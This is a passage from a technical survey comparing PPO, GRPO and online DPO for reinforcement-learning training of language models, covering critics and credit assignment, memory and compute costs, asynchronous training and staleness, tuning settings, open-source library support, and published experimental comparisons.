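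A critic can greatly reduce compute when batches are small. PPO with α = 0.5 and 128 rollouts scored slightly higher than GRPO with 512, and took an estimated 91 GPU-hours, compared with GRPO's 342. PPO's figure leaves out about 50 GPU-hours of critic pretraining, which all the terminal PPO runs shared. For a developer training only one model, including the pretraining brings PPO's total to about 141 GPU-hours, still less than half of GRPO's. At 2,048 rollouts, however, GRPO matched PPO with 18 to 29% less compute.

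Wei and colleagues explain the pattern with two properties of a gradient estimate. Its alignment $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the average estimate and the true policy gradient. Its noise scale $\nu$ is the variance of a single rollout's estimate divided by the squared length of the average. With $B$ rollouts per update, the expected cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is roughly

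$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}.$$

A larger batch reduces noise but can't raise the cosine above $c$. Suppose bootstrapping from an imperfect critic gives PPO an alignment $c$ of 0.8 and a noise scale of 500, while GRPO has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 2,000. With 100 rollouts, the expected cosine is 0.33 for PPO and 0.22 for GRPO. With 10,000, it is 0.78 for PPO and 0.91 for GRPO. GRPO overtakes PPO at about 2,200 rollouts. If PPO relies less on the critic's predictions, its $c$ rises and GRPO needs a larger batch to overtake it, which fits the results for α.

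They checked this account on two simulated control tasks, Pendulum and HalfCheetah, where they could estimate the true gradient from about two million rollouts. In HalfCheetah, the formula's predictions had a median error of 0.003. PPO always had lower alignment than GRPO there, and it had a lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons.

A critic helps more in longer tasks. For a reward between 0 and 1, Wei and colleagues prove that the variance of a simple policy-gradient estimate grows at most in proportion to the number of actions, as it did in the example of the 100 irrelevant choices. When they lengthened HalfCheetah from 5 to 200 actions, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032. When they lengthened Pendulum, the batch size at which GRPO overtook PPO with α = 0.1 rose from 4 to 65,536. In the longest HalfCheetah task, PPO with either of the higher α values still outperformed GRPO at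 the largest batch size.

On the control tasks, PPO with λ = 1, where the critic serves only as a baseline, performed almost exactly as well as with α = 1.5. This suggests that the critic's advantage doesn't come mainly from picking out decisive steps through bootstrapping.

The terminal results come from one training run per setting, so their error estimates cover only variation in the evaluation. Wei and colleagues compared estimated gradients with the true gradient only in the control tasks. The two language-model settings differ in model and domain as well as length. Every run within a setting made the same number of updates, so the experiments don't show whether small-batch GRPO would catch up with longer training. They also didn't include online DPO. Online DPO spreads one comparison over two whole responses, so its noise should also grow with length, but the batch size it would need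 is unknown.

### One rollout per task in GLM-5.2

A long agent task can take hours, and GRPO can't use the first rollout in a group until the last one finishes. Hou and colleagues developed Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization (SAO), which trains on one rollout per task as soon as it is ready and uses a critic for the baseline. The Chinese developer Z.ai used SAO to train GLM-5.2, an open model with about 750 billion parameters. According to the news article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, Z.ai had used GRPO for earlier GLM models. The new tasks ran so long that the team split each attempt into pieces, which it could not easily average across a group.

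The controlled comparison used a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 128 rollouts per update. For GRPO, these were 8 attempts at each of 16 prompts. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the model solved 23.0% before training, 27.0% after GRPO and 29.8% after SAO, a difference of only 14 problems between the two methods. SAO scored about four points higher than GRPO on each of four mathematics benchmarks where the model could run Python.

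Both methods in that comparison dropped every token whose importance ratio fell outside a set range. This rule mattered more than the critic. On AIME 2025, ordinary GRPO reached 84.2% before collapsing at about step 160. With the rule, it reached 93.5%, and SAO reached 97.3%. *VAPO*, which has a critic but not the rule, also collapsed.

Hou and colleagues updated SAO's critic twice for every policy update. Updating it only once lowered accuracy on BeyondAIME, a harder benchmark, from 74.8% to 69.8%. The rollout also contains tool outputs, which the policy didn't write. SAO skips these tokens when it computes advantages, and compares the critic's prediction at the end of one action with its prediction at the start of the next.

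Hou and colleagues also tested whether to assign credit to each token or to a whole turn. After 400 steps, the model scored 66.8% on BeyondAIME when each token had its own advantage, and 60.5% or 62.8% when all the tokens in a turn shared one, depending on how the critic scored the turn. This is the most direct evidence here that finer credit helps, although the coarser versions also changed how the critic was trained or read. Hou and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to smaller models, shorter rollouts or training on human preferences. Their batch of 128 is also in the range where Wei and colleagues found critics most useful.

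A critic trained without such care can be worse than having no critic. In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) paused agents partway through household and shopping tasks, tried several next actions, and ran each one to the end several times. Far from the end of a task, an ordinary PPO critic ranked the actions little better than chance. With a 1.5B model, PPO completed 54.4% of the household tasks and GRPO completed 72.8%. Their method, SCALE, trains the critic to predict eventual success as well as reward, and relies on that prediction only as far as it has proved accurate. SCALE improved success rates by up to 4.1 points over the methods they compared it with.

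### Re-sampling from the middle of a rollout

Instead of using a critic, VinePPO estimates the value of an intermediate point in a response by having the policy finish the response from there several times and averaging the rewards. If 3 of 10 continuations from just before A's second step reach 408, and 9 of 10 from just after it do, the step gets a credit of 0.60. There is no systematic error, because no network has to learn the values. But the estimate has a standard error of about 0.17, and crediting this one step took 20 extra continuations. In an agent task, each continuation could involve dozens of tool calls.

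Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS*, combine a critic with selective re-sampling. Their agents periodically replace their history with a shorter summary, and these points divide a rollout into segments. At each such point, FOCUS estimates how much one more continuation would reduce the error in the value estimate, and it samples where the expected reduction is largest. It then blends the critic's prediction $V$ with the average result $\bar G$ of $n$ continuations:

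$$\tilde V = \frac{V + n \bar G}{1 + n}.$$

If the critic predicts 0.5 and three continuations all succeed, the blended value is 0.875. The change in this value over a segment becomes the advantage for every token the policy wrote in it. The critic is also trained to predict the sampled results, so its later predictions should need less checking.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with three methods and gave each the same amount of generation per step.

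| Benchmark | GRPO | VinePPO | FOCUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (search over documents) | 48.2 | 46.6 | 55.4 |
| DeonticBench (applying legal rules) | 52.4 | 49.4 | 56.5 |
| LocBench (finding the file to change) | 70.1 | 67.8 | 72.4 |

VinePPO came last on all three benchmarks, so its better credit assignment didn't make up for the extra rollouts it needed. FOCUS's lead over GRPO has a 90% confidence interval of 2.4 to 12.1 points on BrowseComp-Plus and 0.6 to 7.7 on DeonticBench. The interval includes zero on LocBench, and also for a 27B model on DeonticBench, where FOCUS led by 2.0 points. These intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for differences between training runs. The main comparison also has no ordinary PPO run, so it can't separate the benefit of selective sampling from that of having a critic at all.

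### Pairwise losses on long agent tasks

Much less is known about online DPO on tasks like these. Wei, Hou and Jiang and their colleagues all left it out of their comparisons. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues suggest that DPO on complete agent rollouts could learn the best way to explore, but they did not test this.

Their derivation also fits agents less well than plain text, because it assumes that the next state is always the text so far plus the new token. When an agent searches the web, lucky or unlucky results change the value of the state in ways that the agent's token probabilities don't reflect. Those changes don't cancel when the terms are summed. A pair of rollouts may therefore differ partly in luck, which the DPO loss treats as a difference in quality.

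This problem is worse for longer responses. Two attempts at a terminal task may diverge after the first command, so little of their text cancels, and one verdict has to cover tens of thousands of tokens. A developer could restart both attempts from the same intermediate point, as VinePPO does, so that the verdict applied only to what came after it. That would require many more comparisons and a sandbox whose state can be copied. Larger batches should also help online DPO, as they helped GRPO, but it is unclear whether online DPO would match PPO at a practical batch size.

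## What each method takes to build and run

Memory and time limit the batch size a developer can use. PPO needs the most memory because it trains a critic as well as the policy. Online DPO and GRPO train only the policy, and differ mainly in how many responses they generate and how many they train on.

### Memory for 8-billion-parameter models

All three methods need a policy and a judge, and PPO also needs a critic. Online DPO always needs a reference policy, but PPO and GRPO need one only if they use a KL penalty.

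In ordinary mixed-precision training with the Adam optimizer, each trained parameter takes about 16 bytes of memory: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for Adam's two running averages. A frozen parameter takes only 2 bytes, so a network with 8 billion parameters needs about 128 GB if it is trained and 16 GB if it is frozen.

| Memory in GB | Policy | Critic | Reference policy | Reward model | Total |
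|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 128 | 128 | 16 | 16 | 288 |
| Online DPO | 128 | none | 16 | 16 | 160 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 128 | none | 16 | 16 | 160 |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 128 | none | none | 16 | 144 |

The totals leave out activations (the intermediate results a network stores during an update) and the extra copy of the policy that generates responses. If the judge is a program instead of a reward model, every total falls by 16 GB.

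Online DPO needs 128 GB less memory than PPO, a 44% reduction. It needs the same amount as GRPO with a KL penalty, and 16 GB more than GRPO without one. Offline DPO can avoid keeping the reference policy in memory by computing its log-probabilities for every stored response before training begins. Online DPO can't do this because its responses are generated during training.

Developers can also reduce the critic's memory use. Bai and colleagues froze its attention layers and trained only the feed-forward and output layers. Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of the weights in a typical 8B model, so such a critic would need roughly 90 GB instead of 128 GB. Training small LoRA adapters instead of the full weights narrows the memory gap much further, because the policy, reference policy and critic can share the 8 billion frozen base weights.

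### Where the time in a training step goes

Between generation and the weight updates, the judge scores the responses, and the other networks process them to compute the log-probabilities and, in PPO, the critic's predictions. Processing a finished response takes one forward pass. An update takes about three times as long, because it adds a backward pass that takes roughly twice as long as the forward one. If all the networks are the same size, the work after generation is as follows.

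| Forward passes per response, or equivalent | PPO | GRPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Log-probabilities under the sampling policy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Log-probabilities under the reference policy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Critic's predictions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy update | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Critic update | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 5 |

The number of passes per prompt depends on the number of responses. PPO takes 10 passes with one response, and GRPO takes 96 with a group of 16. Online DPO takes 10 if it samples two responses. If it scores 16 responses and trains on only the best and the worst, it takes 24 passes, 16 of them for scoring. That is a quarter of GRPO's work after generation, but Online DPO still has to generate as many responses.

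Online DPO doesn't need log-probabilities from the sampling policy because its loss has no importance ratio. PPO and GRPO may need an extra forward pass to compute them. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) estimates that, for a step with 2,048 responses, this pass takes 9% to 18% as much GPU time as generation. PPO and GRPO can skip it if they make only one update per batch or if the sampling software has stored the log-probabilities.

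Generation usually takes longer than everything else in the training step. The policy generates one token at a time, and *SortedRL* (2026) explains that the speed depends mostly on how fast the GPU can read the model's weights from memory. But during an update, all the tokens of a response go through the network together.

The share of each training step spent generating responses varies with the task. Gholipour et al. (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, timed GRPO on Qwen3-32B, using prompt and response lengths from real traffic on Microsoft's Azure service. Generation took 49% of the step, and 58% when they lengthened the responses to imitate long reasoning. In *EfficientRollout* (2026), generation averaged 64% of the step for Qwen2.5-7B.

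Generation takes an even larger share of the time on agent tasks. In *PEARL*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on software problems with 32 GPUs for generation and 8 for training, and generation still took 81.8% of the time. Going from 16 to 24 GPUs had cut generation time by only 10.3%, because each GPU handled fewer responses but still had to read the same weights for every token.

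These shares limit how much time online DPO can save by training on 2 responses out of 16. Even if all the work after generation fell by seven eighths, the step would be at most 31% shorter in the Qwen2.5-7B example and 16% shorter in the agent example. If generation and training run at the same time on separate GPUs and generation is slower, the step doesn't get shorter unless the developer moves some training GPUs to generation.

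### Stragglers and asynchronous training

A few very long responses account for much of the generation time. When *EfficientRollout* timed one step of Llama 3.1 8B, half the responses finished within 10 seconds, 90% within 16 and 99% within 30, but the last took 123. For three quarters of that time, the GPUs were working on less than 1% of the responses. In an agent task that *Heddle* (2026) measured, the slowest attempt took more than four times as long as the median.

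In synchronous training, the update must wait for that last response. Asynchronous training avoids the wait by continuing to generate while the trainer updates the policy on finished responses. Those responses come from a slightly older policy, and their staleness is the number of updates it lags behind the current one. Developers usually limit staleness. Prime Intellect's *Async*, the documentation for its PRIME-RL library, gives a default of two steps, and Zhu and colleagues allowed one. Synchronous training is more stable and, as *WAR* (2026) notes, easier to debug and reproduce.

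GRPO benefits less from asynchronous training than PPO does, because a group isn't complete until its slowest response finishes. Suppose each response independently follows the Llama timings above. A single response is then ready within 16 seconds 90% of the time, both responses in a pair 81% of the time, and all 16 responses in a group only 19% of the time. Hou and colleagues point out that the responses that finish early grow stale while they wait. Online DPO with two samples has a much shorter wait than GRPO with 16, but it loses this advantage if it generates 16 responses and picks the best and worst.

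The limit on staleness can also bias the training data toward short responses. Long responses take more time to generate, so they tend to be the stalest, and a rule that discards stale responses will remove more of them. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested a GRPO variant in a setup where longer responses were staler, and the variant did better than ordinary GRPO.

After an update, the trainer has to send the new weights to the GPUs that generate responses. Both sides usually pause until the slowest receiver has installed the weights, according to *When Shards Fly* (2026). An 8B policy at 2 bytes per parameter is 16 GB, which takes about 0.16 seconds to send over an 800-gigabit link like the one in Zhu and colleagues' cluster, but more than two minutes over a one-gigabit internet connection. PRIME-RL's default of two steps is meant to hide such delays.

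Weight synchronization hardly affects the choice between online DPO, PPO and GRPO, because all three send only the policy, and PPO's critic can stay with the trainer. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) notes that the synchronization overhead grows almost in proportion to model size. Its lossless compression shrinks the data by up to about 100 times.

Some systems update the weights while a response is still being generated. In the setup Bai and colleagues used, generation pauses, loads the new weights and continues from the same token. One response can therefore contain text from several versions of the policy. The software has to record each token's probability during generation, because no single old policy could reproduce them all afterwards.

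### Differences between sampling and training software

Most projects use one program to generate responses and another to train, because generation is faster with a dedicated library. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that vLLM, a library built for generation, generated responses from a 7B model 12 times faster than Hugging Face's Transformers, which is commonly used for training.

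The trainer and sampler perform the same calculations in slightly different ways, so they can assign different probabilities to a token even when their weights are identical. These small differences can add up. If the trainer's probability for every token were 0.1% higher than the sampler's, its probability for a 1,000-token response would be 2.7 times as high. The importance ratio would then indicate that the policy had changed when it hadn't.

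Lower numerical precision speeds up generation further but makes the mismatch worse. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical guide to these problems, describes a compressed mixture-of-experts sampler that sent tokens through different subnetworks than the original model would have.

PPO and GRPO can correct for the mismatch between the trainer's and sampler's probabilities by dividing the trainer's probability by the one the sampler recorded. Online DPO is less exposed because the trainer computes both the policy and reference probabilities in its implicit reward. The sampler's numerical errors therefore affect which responses it generates, but not the loss on them.

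### Which losses tolerate stale responses

Noukhovitch and colleagues compared PPO, RLOO and online DPO on stale data. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy to summarize Reddit posts and used a larger reward model in place of human judgement. In each round, they generated $N$ batches of responses and then made $N$ updates, so the last update used responses that were $N-1$ updates old.

PPO did best with fresh data, at $N = 1$. It lost little at $N = 2$, then declined steadily as $N$ grew. Online DPO kept far more of its performance and was the only method that still learned reasonably well at $N = 64$.

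Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest that online DPO tolerates stale data better than PPO because it contrasts two responses to each prompt. PPO saw only one response per prompt, but the extra response does not seem to explain the difference by itself, since imitating the better of two responses also did badly on stale data. Larger policies tolerated staleness better, but larger reward models did not help.

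They then tested real asynchronous training with online DPO, in which the model always trained on responses generated one step earlier. A Llama 3.1 8B chatbot's responses beat human-written ones 57.2% of the time, the same as with synchronous training, and the chatbot took 38% less time to train. On grade-school math, a 1B model scored 52.6% after 129 minutes, compared with 52.2% after 218 minutes of synchronous training. Another team's PPO run had scored 50.3% after 864 minutes on comparable GPUs, but it used different software, so the times aren't a fair comparison of the algorithms.

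Noukhovitch and colleagues found that extra samples helped when the generation GPU would otherwise have been idle. Pairing the best and worst of four responses roughly doubled the reward gap within a pair, which let them reach the same win rate with half the steps and in just over half the time. However, the policy moved further from the reference, so some of the speedup came from accepting more drift.

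These experiments did not include GRPO, and they predate most of the corrections that developers now use. In *GAC* (2026), uncorrected GRPO lost accuracy when responses were 16 updates old and collapsed at 32. With a correction, Qwen3-8B averaged 53.7% on seven reasoning benchmarks with responses 16 updates old, compared with 53.8% from synchronous training.

The learning rate matters as much as the delay, because it determines how far the policy moves in each update. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied both on Llama models with 1B and 3B parameters. Training stayed stable as long as $S\eta$ was below a roughly constant limit, where $S$ is the number of updates between weight transfers and $\eta$ is the learning rate. A developer who transfers weights every 16 updates instead of every 4 would therefore need about a quarter of the learning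 rate.

Among the runs that collapsed, the number of updates before collapse was roughly inversely proportional to the learning rate $\eta$. Halving the learning rate can therefore only delay collapse, and a long period of rising rewards doesn't prove that a run is stable.

*Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the instability to importance weights, which become very uneven when responses are old. The effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, measures how uneven they are. Four responses with equal weights count as four, but with weights of 10, 1, 1 and 1 count as only 1.6. Huang and colleagues lower the learning rate when this number falls and choose a baseline that minimizes the noise. Training then remained stable with responses up to 128 steps old.

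When ordinary PPO trains on old data, many tokens are already beyond its clipping limit before the update begins. Decoupled PPO instead uses a separate, more recent policy for clipping, and uses the original sampling policy only to correct for the age of the data. *A-3PO* (Li, Wu and Shen, 2026) aims to make decoupled PPO faster.

Staleness is therefore a weaker reason to choose online DPO than it was in 2024. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) concludes that GRPO can learn from much older responses than developers had assumed, provided developers deal with the instability. Online DPO may still be simpler to run asynchronously, since it needs neither stored probabilities nor a correction. But the evidence that it tolerates stale responses comes mostly from experiments on writing short summaries, and it is unclear how it would compare with the corrected versions of GRPO on long reasoning.

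### Settings and common failures

Each method has a few settings that cause most of the trouble.

| Method | Settings that need most care | Common failures | What to monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Critic's learning rate, λ, clipping range | Critic's errors mislead the policy | Critic's error against final rewards |
| GRPO | Group size, batch size, loss averaging | No signal from equal rewards, runaway length | Share of groups with equal rewards, response length |
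| Online DPO | β, rule for choosing pairs, reference schedule | Chosen responses lose probability, unchecked drift | Log-probability of chosen responses, KL divergence |

PPO has the most to tune because it trains both a policy and a critic. In NVIDIA's *Train with Single-Controller (Async GRPO and PPO)*, for example, developers set the number of passes over each batch separately for the policy and the critic.

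For GRPO, the total batch size may matter more than the group size. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with 8 responses to each of 128 prompts, then with 16 responses to each of 64. Both setups total 1,024 responses, and their learning curves were similar. However, the training favoured prompts that the policy solved about half the time, and a group of 8 responses to such a prompt almost always contains both right and wrong answers. Group size should matter more when prompts are hard.

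Changing the batch size also requires changing the learning rate. When the batch size doubled and the learning rate stayed fixed, GRPO needed 67% more responses to reach the same accuracy. Scaling the learning rate with the square root of the batch size kept learning per response about the same from 64 to 1,024 prompts. With this adjustment, larger batches reached the target accuracy up to 29% sooner because they use the GPUs more efficiently during generation.

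GRPO can still fail with reasonable settings. Verma describes a search agent whose entropy, the variety in its token choices, collapsed at step 30. In another run, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. A developer watching only the reward would have missed the second failure, so all of these methods need regular tests on separate problems.

Online DPO has the fewest settings, but the learning rate and the length of training need as much attention as β, because β does not cap how far the model drifts when the same response always wins. Hugging Face's *Online DPO Trainer* uses a learning rate of 0.0000005 by default and β = 0.1 in its test runs. It records the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses separately, so a developer can see when both are falling. It can also penalize responses that reach the length limit without ending.

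### Support in open libraries

Online DPO has the simplest loss of the three, but GRPO has the best software. TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models, had about 3 million downloads a month when version 1.0 came out in March 2026. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) lists GRPO, RLOO and offline DPO among the library's stable trainers, while Hugging Face's *TRL* lists online DPO and PPO as experimental.

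| Library | PPO | GRPO | Online DPO | Infrastructure burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | experimental | stable | experimental | low |
| OpenRLHF | yes | yes | not listed | high |
| verl | yes | yes | not listed | very high |
| OAT | yes | yes | yes | medium |

The last column gives ratings from Hugging Face, which naturally favour its product, TRL. TRL can run on a single GPU. OpenRLHF and verl need Ray, a system for coordinating work across machines, but verl has trained models with up to 671 billion parameters. OAT supports all three methods, but Hugging Face describes it as research-scale, and it had only 218 downloads a month.

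According to Hugging Face's *Experimental*, the company may change or remove experimental trainers in any release without warning, and it advises against using them in production. The online DPO trainer did work in Hugging Face's tests on summaries, where it raised a 6.9B model's win rate against reference summaries from 41.5% to 74.2%. It accepts a judge, a reward model or a custom scoring function, and it can generate with vLLM, while TRL lists no vLLM support for PPO.

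The newest features tend to reach GRPO first. TRL now has an asynchronous GRPO trainer, and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes a setting that discards responses staler than a chosen limit. PRIME-RL also trains asynchronously in the style of GRPO. PPO has regained some support, since NVIDIA's library runs both methods asynchronously. Bai and colleagues used slime, another open library, to run GRPO and a method with a critic in one asynchronous pipeline.

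A developer can also add online DPO to an existing GRPO trainer, which already samples several responses, scores them and, if it has a KL penalty, computes reference log-probabilities. The new code has to choose a pair of responses, keep them together during the update and replace the loss. GRPO computes its advantages before the update, so the trainer can then send a group's responses to different GPUs. In online DPO, the weight on each response depends on the current log-probabilities of both, so splitting the pair would give the wrong gradient.

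## Experiments that compare online DPO with PPO and GRPO

By early 2024, DPO led many academic benchmarks, while ChatGPT and Claude relied on PPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues (not the team behind BPO) set out to explain this mismatch in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024). They compared PPO with offline DPO and with DPO-Iter, which trains in rounds. In each round, the latest policy writes new responses, a judge labels them, and the policy then becomes the reference for the next round. Each round spans many updates, so DPO-Iter is semi-online at best.

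One experiment trained Llama 2 7B on a dialogue task and scored the results with a reward model that none of the methods had used in training. Llama 2 7B scored 0.532 before preference training, 0.611 after offline DPO, 0.678 after DPO-Iter and 0.718 after PPO. Training on newer responses therefore closed about three fifths of the gap between offline DPO and PPO. The remaining gap is small and could come from the loss, the long rounds or tuning. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer to DPO-Iter's on 36 of 100 prompts and DPO-Iter's on 28, a difference of about one standard error.

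On a safety task tested by Xu and colleagues, offline DPO gave safe answers 55.4% of the time. DPO-Iter reached 99.7% after two rounds, roughly matching PPO's 99.5%, but its answers were much less helpful. It scored −2.96 for helpfulness and PPO scored 1.69, on a scale where a published model scores zero. That gap is hard to attribute to the loss function, because PPO's own helpfulness ranged from 5.88 to −8.04 when the researchers changed which comparisons the reward model learned from.

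### Why DPO failed on code in 2024

The most cited result against DPO comes from APPS, a set of competition-style programming problems with tests. Xu and colleagues measured how often at least one of five generated programs solved an introductory problem.

| Model | Before | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| Code Llama 13B | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| Code Llama 34B | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |

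DPO made every model worse, even though the tests measure correctness almost perfectly. But these DPO runs were not online. The starting model wrote five programs for each problem, and when all five failed, the researchers used a solution from the dataset as the chosen response. On these hard problems, DPO was therefore training the model to prefer a program it would rarely have written. DPO made one pass over these pairs, while PPO kept sampling new programs for up to 16 passes.

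The same effect was more extreme on the harder CodeContests problems, where both programs in a pair came from the dataset. After one training pass, the DPO model wrote meaningless fragments and solved no problems. DPO-Iter solved 3.2% of the test problems, compared with 15.2% for the model before training and 22.4% for PPO.

DPO also depended much more than PPO on the model it started from. Without supervised training on solutions to programming problems, a 13B model's average score on APPS fell from 12.8% to 0.24% with DPO, but only from 15.1% to 13.8% with PPO.

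Xu and colleagues support these results with a small example. Suppose a dataset contains only one preference, A over B, and the reference policy produces each response half the time. A policy that produces A 10% of the time, never produces B, and produces some third response 90% of the time reaches the lowest possible DPO loss. PPO would avoid this policy because its KL penalty rules out responses that the reference policy never produces. The example applies only to offline DPO, since the fresh samples used in online DPO would soon include the third response.

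PPO also needed tuning to beat DPO. With a batch of 64 and no advantage normalization, PPO scored 18.0% on the introductory problems with the 34B model, far below DPO's 34.2%. Adding normalization raised PPO's score to 38.1%, a larger batch raised it to 42.3%, and a reference policy that slowly follows the trained one raised it to 44.4%.

### The same loss on fresh and stored responses

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested only what fresh sampling adds and did not include PPO. They trained T5 models of 770 million parameters with the IPO loss, both online and offline, on four tasks, including summarization and helpful dialogue. They used an 11B preference model in place of human judgement. The offline runs learned directly from its labels, while the online runs had worse supervision because they learned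 from a smaller model trained on those labels.

Online training outperformed offline training on all four tasks at equal KL divergence from the starting model, and its best policies also beat the best offline ones. Tang and colleagues had tuned the offline runs more heavily, so tuning doesn't explain the difference.

Online training's advantage over offline training does not seem to come mainly from more varied responses. One experiment tested this by saving every pair from an online run, shuffling the pairs, and training a new model on them offline. Although the responses and labels were the same, the new model did little better than ordinary offline training on three of the four tasks. Light shuffling did no harm. So a pair is most useful for training when its responses resemble what the policy currently writes, though they can come from a slightly earlier version of the policy.

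Offline training on better responses, written in pairs by a policy that had finished online training, also barely improved on the starting model. Pairs with at least one response from the starting model worked better, presumably because those responses were still close to what the model itself would write early in training.

The offline policies were nonetheless better at ranking pairs, which is the task the DPO loss describes. Their implicit rewards ranked 60% to 70% of the stored pairs correctly, while those of the online policies stayed near 50%. An online policy's responses move away from each pair after it trains on that pair, so further training does little to preserve its ranking of old pairs. Accuracy on stored pairs is therefore a poor guide to how well a DPO-trained model writes.

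Tang and colleagues also replaced IPO with imitation of the better response in each pair. Online training kept its lead on most tasks, so the gap is not specific to pairwise losses. But with imitation, the shuffled online data worked about as well as the online run, which suggests that pairwise losses are more sensitive to data order. The gap between online and offline training narrowed only slowly as policies grew to 11B parameters.

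### Online DPO against GRPO on one implementation

Lanchantin and colleagues made the closest comparison of online DPO with GRPO. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on mathematics, with an answer checker, and on chat, with the reward model Athene-RM-8B. The mathematics runs used problems from the NuminaMath collection and responses of up to 2,048 tokens, and the chat runs used 1,000 real user requests and responses of up to 1,024 tokens. DPO trained on pairs made of one right and one wrong answer in mathematics, and of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in chat, while GRPO trained on the scores themselves. Their version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards or the length of the response, so it is close to Dr. GRPO.

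These are the mathematics results, in percent, averaged over 50 answers to each problem.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Online DPO and GRPO are within a point of each other on all three tests. The standard error on Math500 is about 1.2 points, so this is a tie. GRPO used groups of 8. Its Math500 score fell to 55.7% with groups of 4 and was 57.6% with groups of 12.

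The tie is weaker evidence about the DPO loss than it seems. The mathematics runs refreshed the reference policy together with the sampling model, which in online DPO means before every update. Every margin is then zero, as in BPO's most frequent setting, and DPO's average update on a prompt points in the same direction as GRPO's, which makes similar results likely.

Semi-online DPO's success is more surprising. At s = 100 it matched the online runs, even though the policy trained on responses up to 99 updates old and implicit rewards had time to build up between refreshes. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang et al., 2024) had already improved reasoning with rounds of DPO on right and wrong answers, refreshing the responses only once per round. A developer who can accept somewhat outdated responses can generate all the responses for an interval in parallel.

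### Chat results and their judges

In the chat runs the reference policy stayed fixed, so the two losses really did differ. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval, corrected for length, and scores on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. Two versions of GPT-4 judged each test. (The headings in the paper's own chat table seem to swap two columns. The labels here follow another of its tables, which repeats some of the scores.)

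| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

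Online DPO scores 3.7 to 7.9 points higher than GRPO in three of the four comparisons, and GRPO scores 3.9 points higher in the fourth. On Arena-Hard, the winner depends on which version of GPT-4 is the judge. Switching from offline to online DPO has a much larger effect, adding between 12 and 30 points.

The lead on AlpacaEval is too large to be noise in the evaluation, but it may not come from the difference in loss. DPO trained on only the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in each set, while GRPO trained on all of them. The penalty coefficient β was also 0.01 for DPO and 0.001 for GRPO, and Lanchantin and colleagues did not compare the policies at equal distance from the reference model. Their error estimates also exclude variation between training runs.

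All of this evidence comes from one 8B model on short, single-turn tasks, and PPO wasn't tested. Lanchantin and colleagues also kept GRPO strictly on-policy, with one update per batch, because they saw no proof that its importance ratios are valid when one advantage covers a whole response. The study therefore can't show whether semi-online GRPO would have done as well as semi-online DPO.

### Keeping online DPO stable

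Online DPO diverged often enough in these experiments that Lanchantin and colleagues describe several remedies. On mathematics, refreshing the reference policy prevented a collapse in response length. Early in training, the model's shorter answers were more often right than its longer ones, so the chosen responses tended to be short. Without refreshes, and especially at higher learning rates, the policy kept shortening its answers until accuracy fell. The chat runs didn't need refreshes, but they were too unstable at s = 100 for that setting to be usable. With only 1,000 prompts in batches of 32, 100 steps cover about three passes over the data.

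Another remedy concerns the Adam optimizer, which divides each weight's average gradient by its typical size plus a small constant, epsilon. For a steady gradient $g$ and learning rate $\eta$, the step is roughly

$$\eta\,\frac{g}{|g| + \epsilon}.$$

With epsilon at the common value of $10^{-8}$, a gradient of $10^{-5}$ still produces 99.9% of a full step, so the weights keep moving even when there is almost nothing left to learn. For mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues raised epsilon to $10^{-4}$, which cuts that step to 9% of a full one but barely changes the step for a gradient of $10^{-2}$. This slows learning, but a higher learning rate or looser gradient clipping can compensate. For chat, they kept the small epsilon and clipped gradients ten times more tightly.

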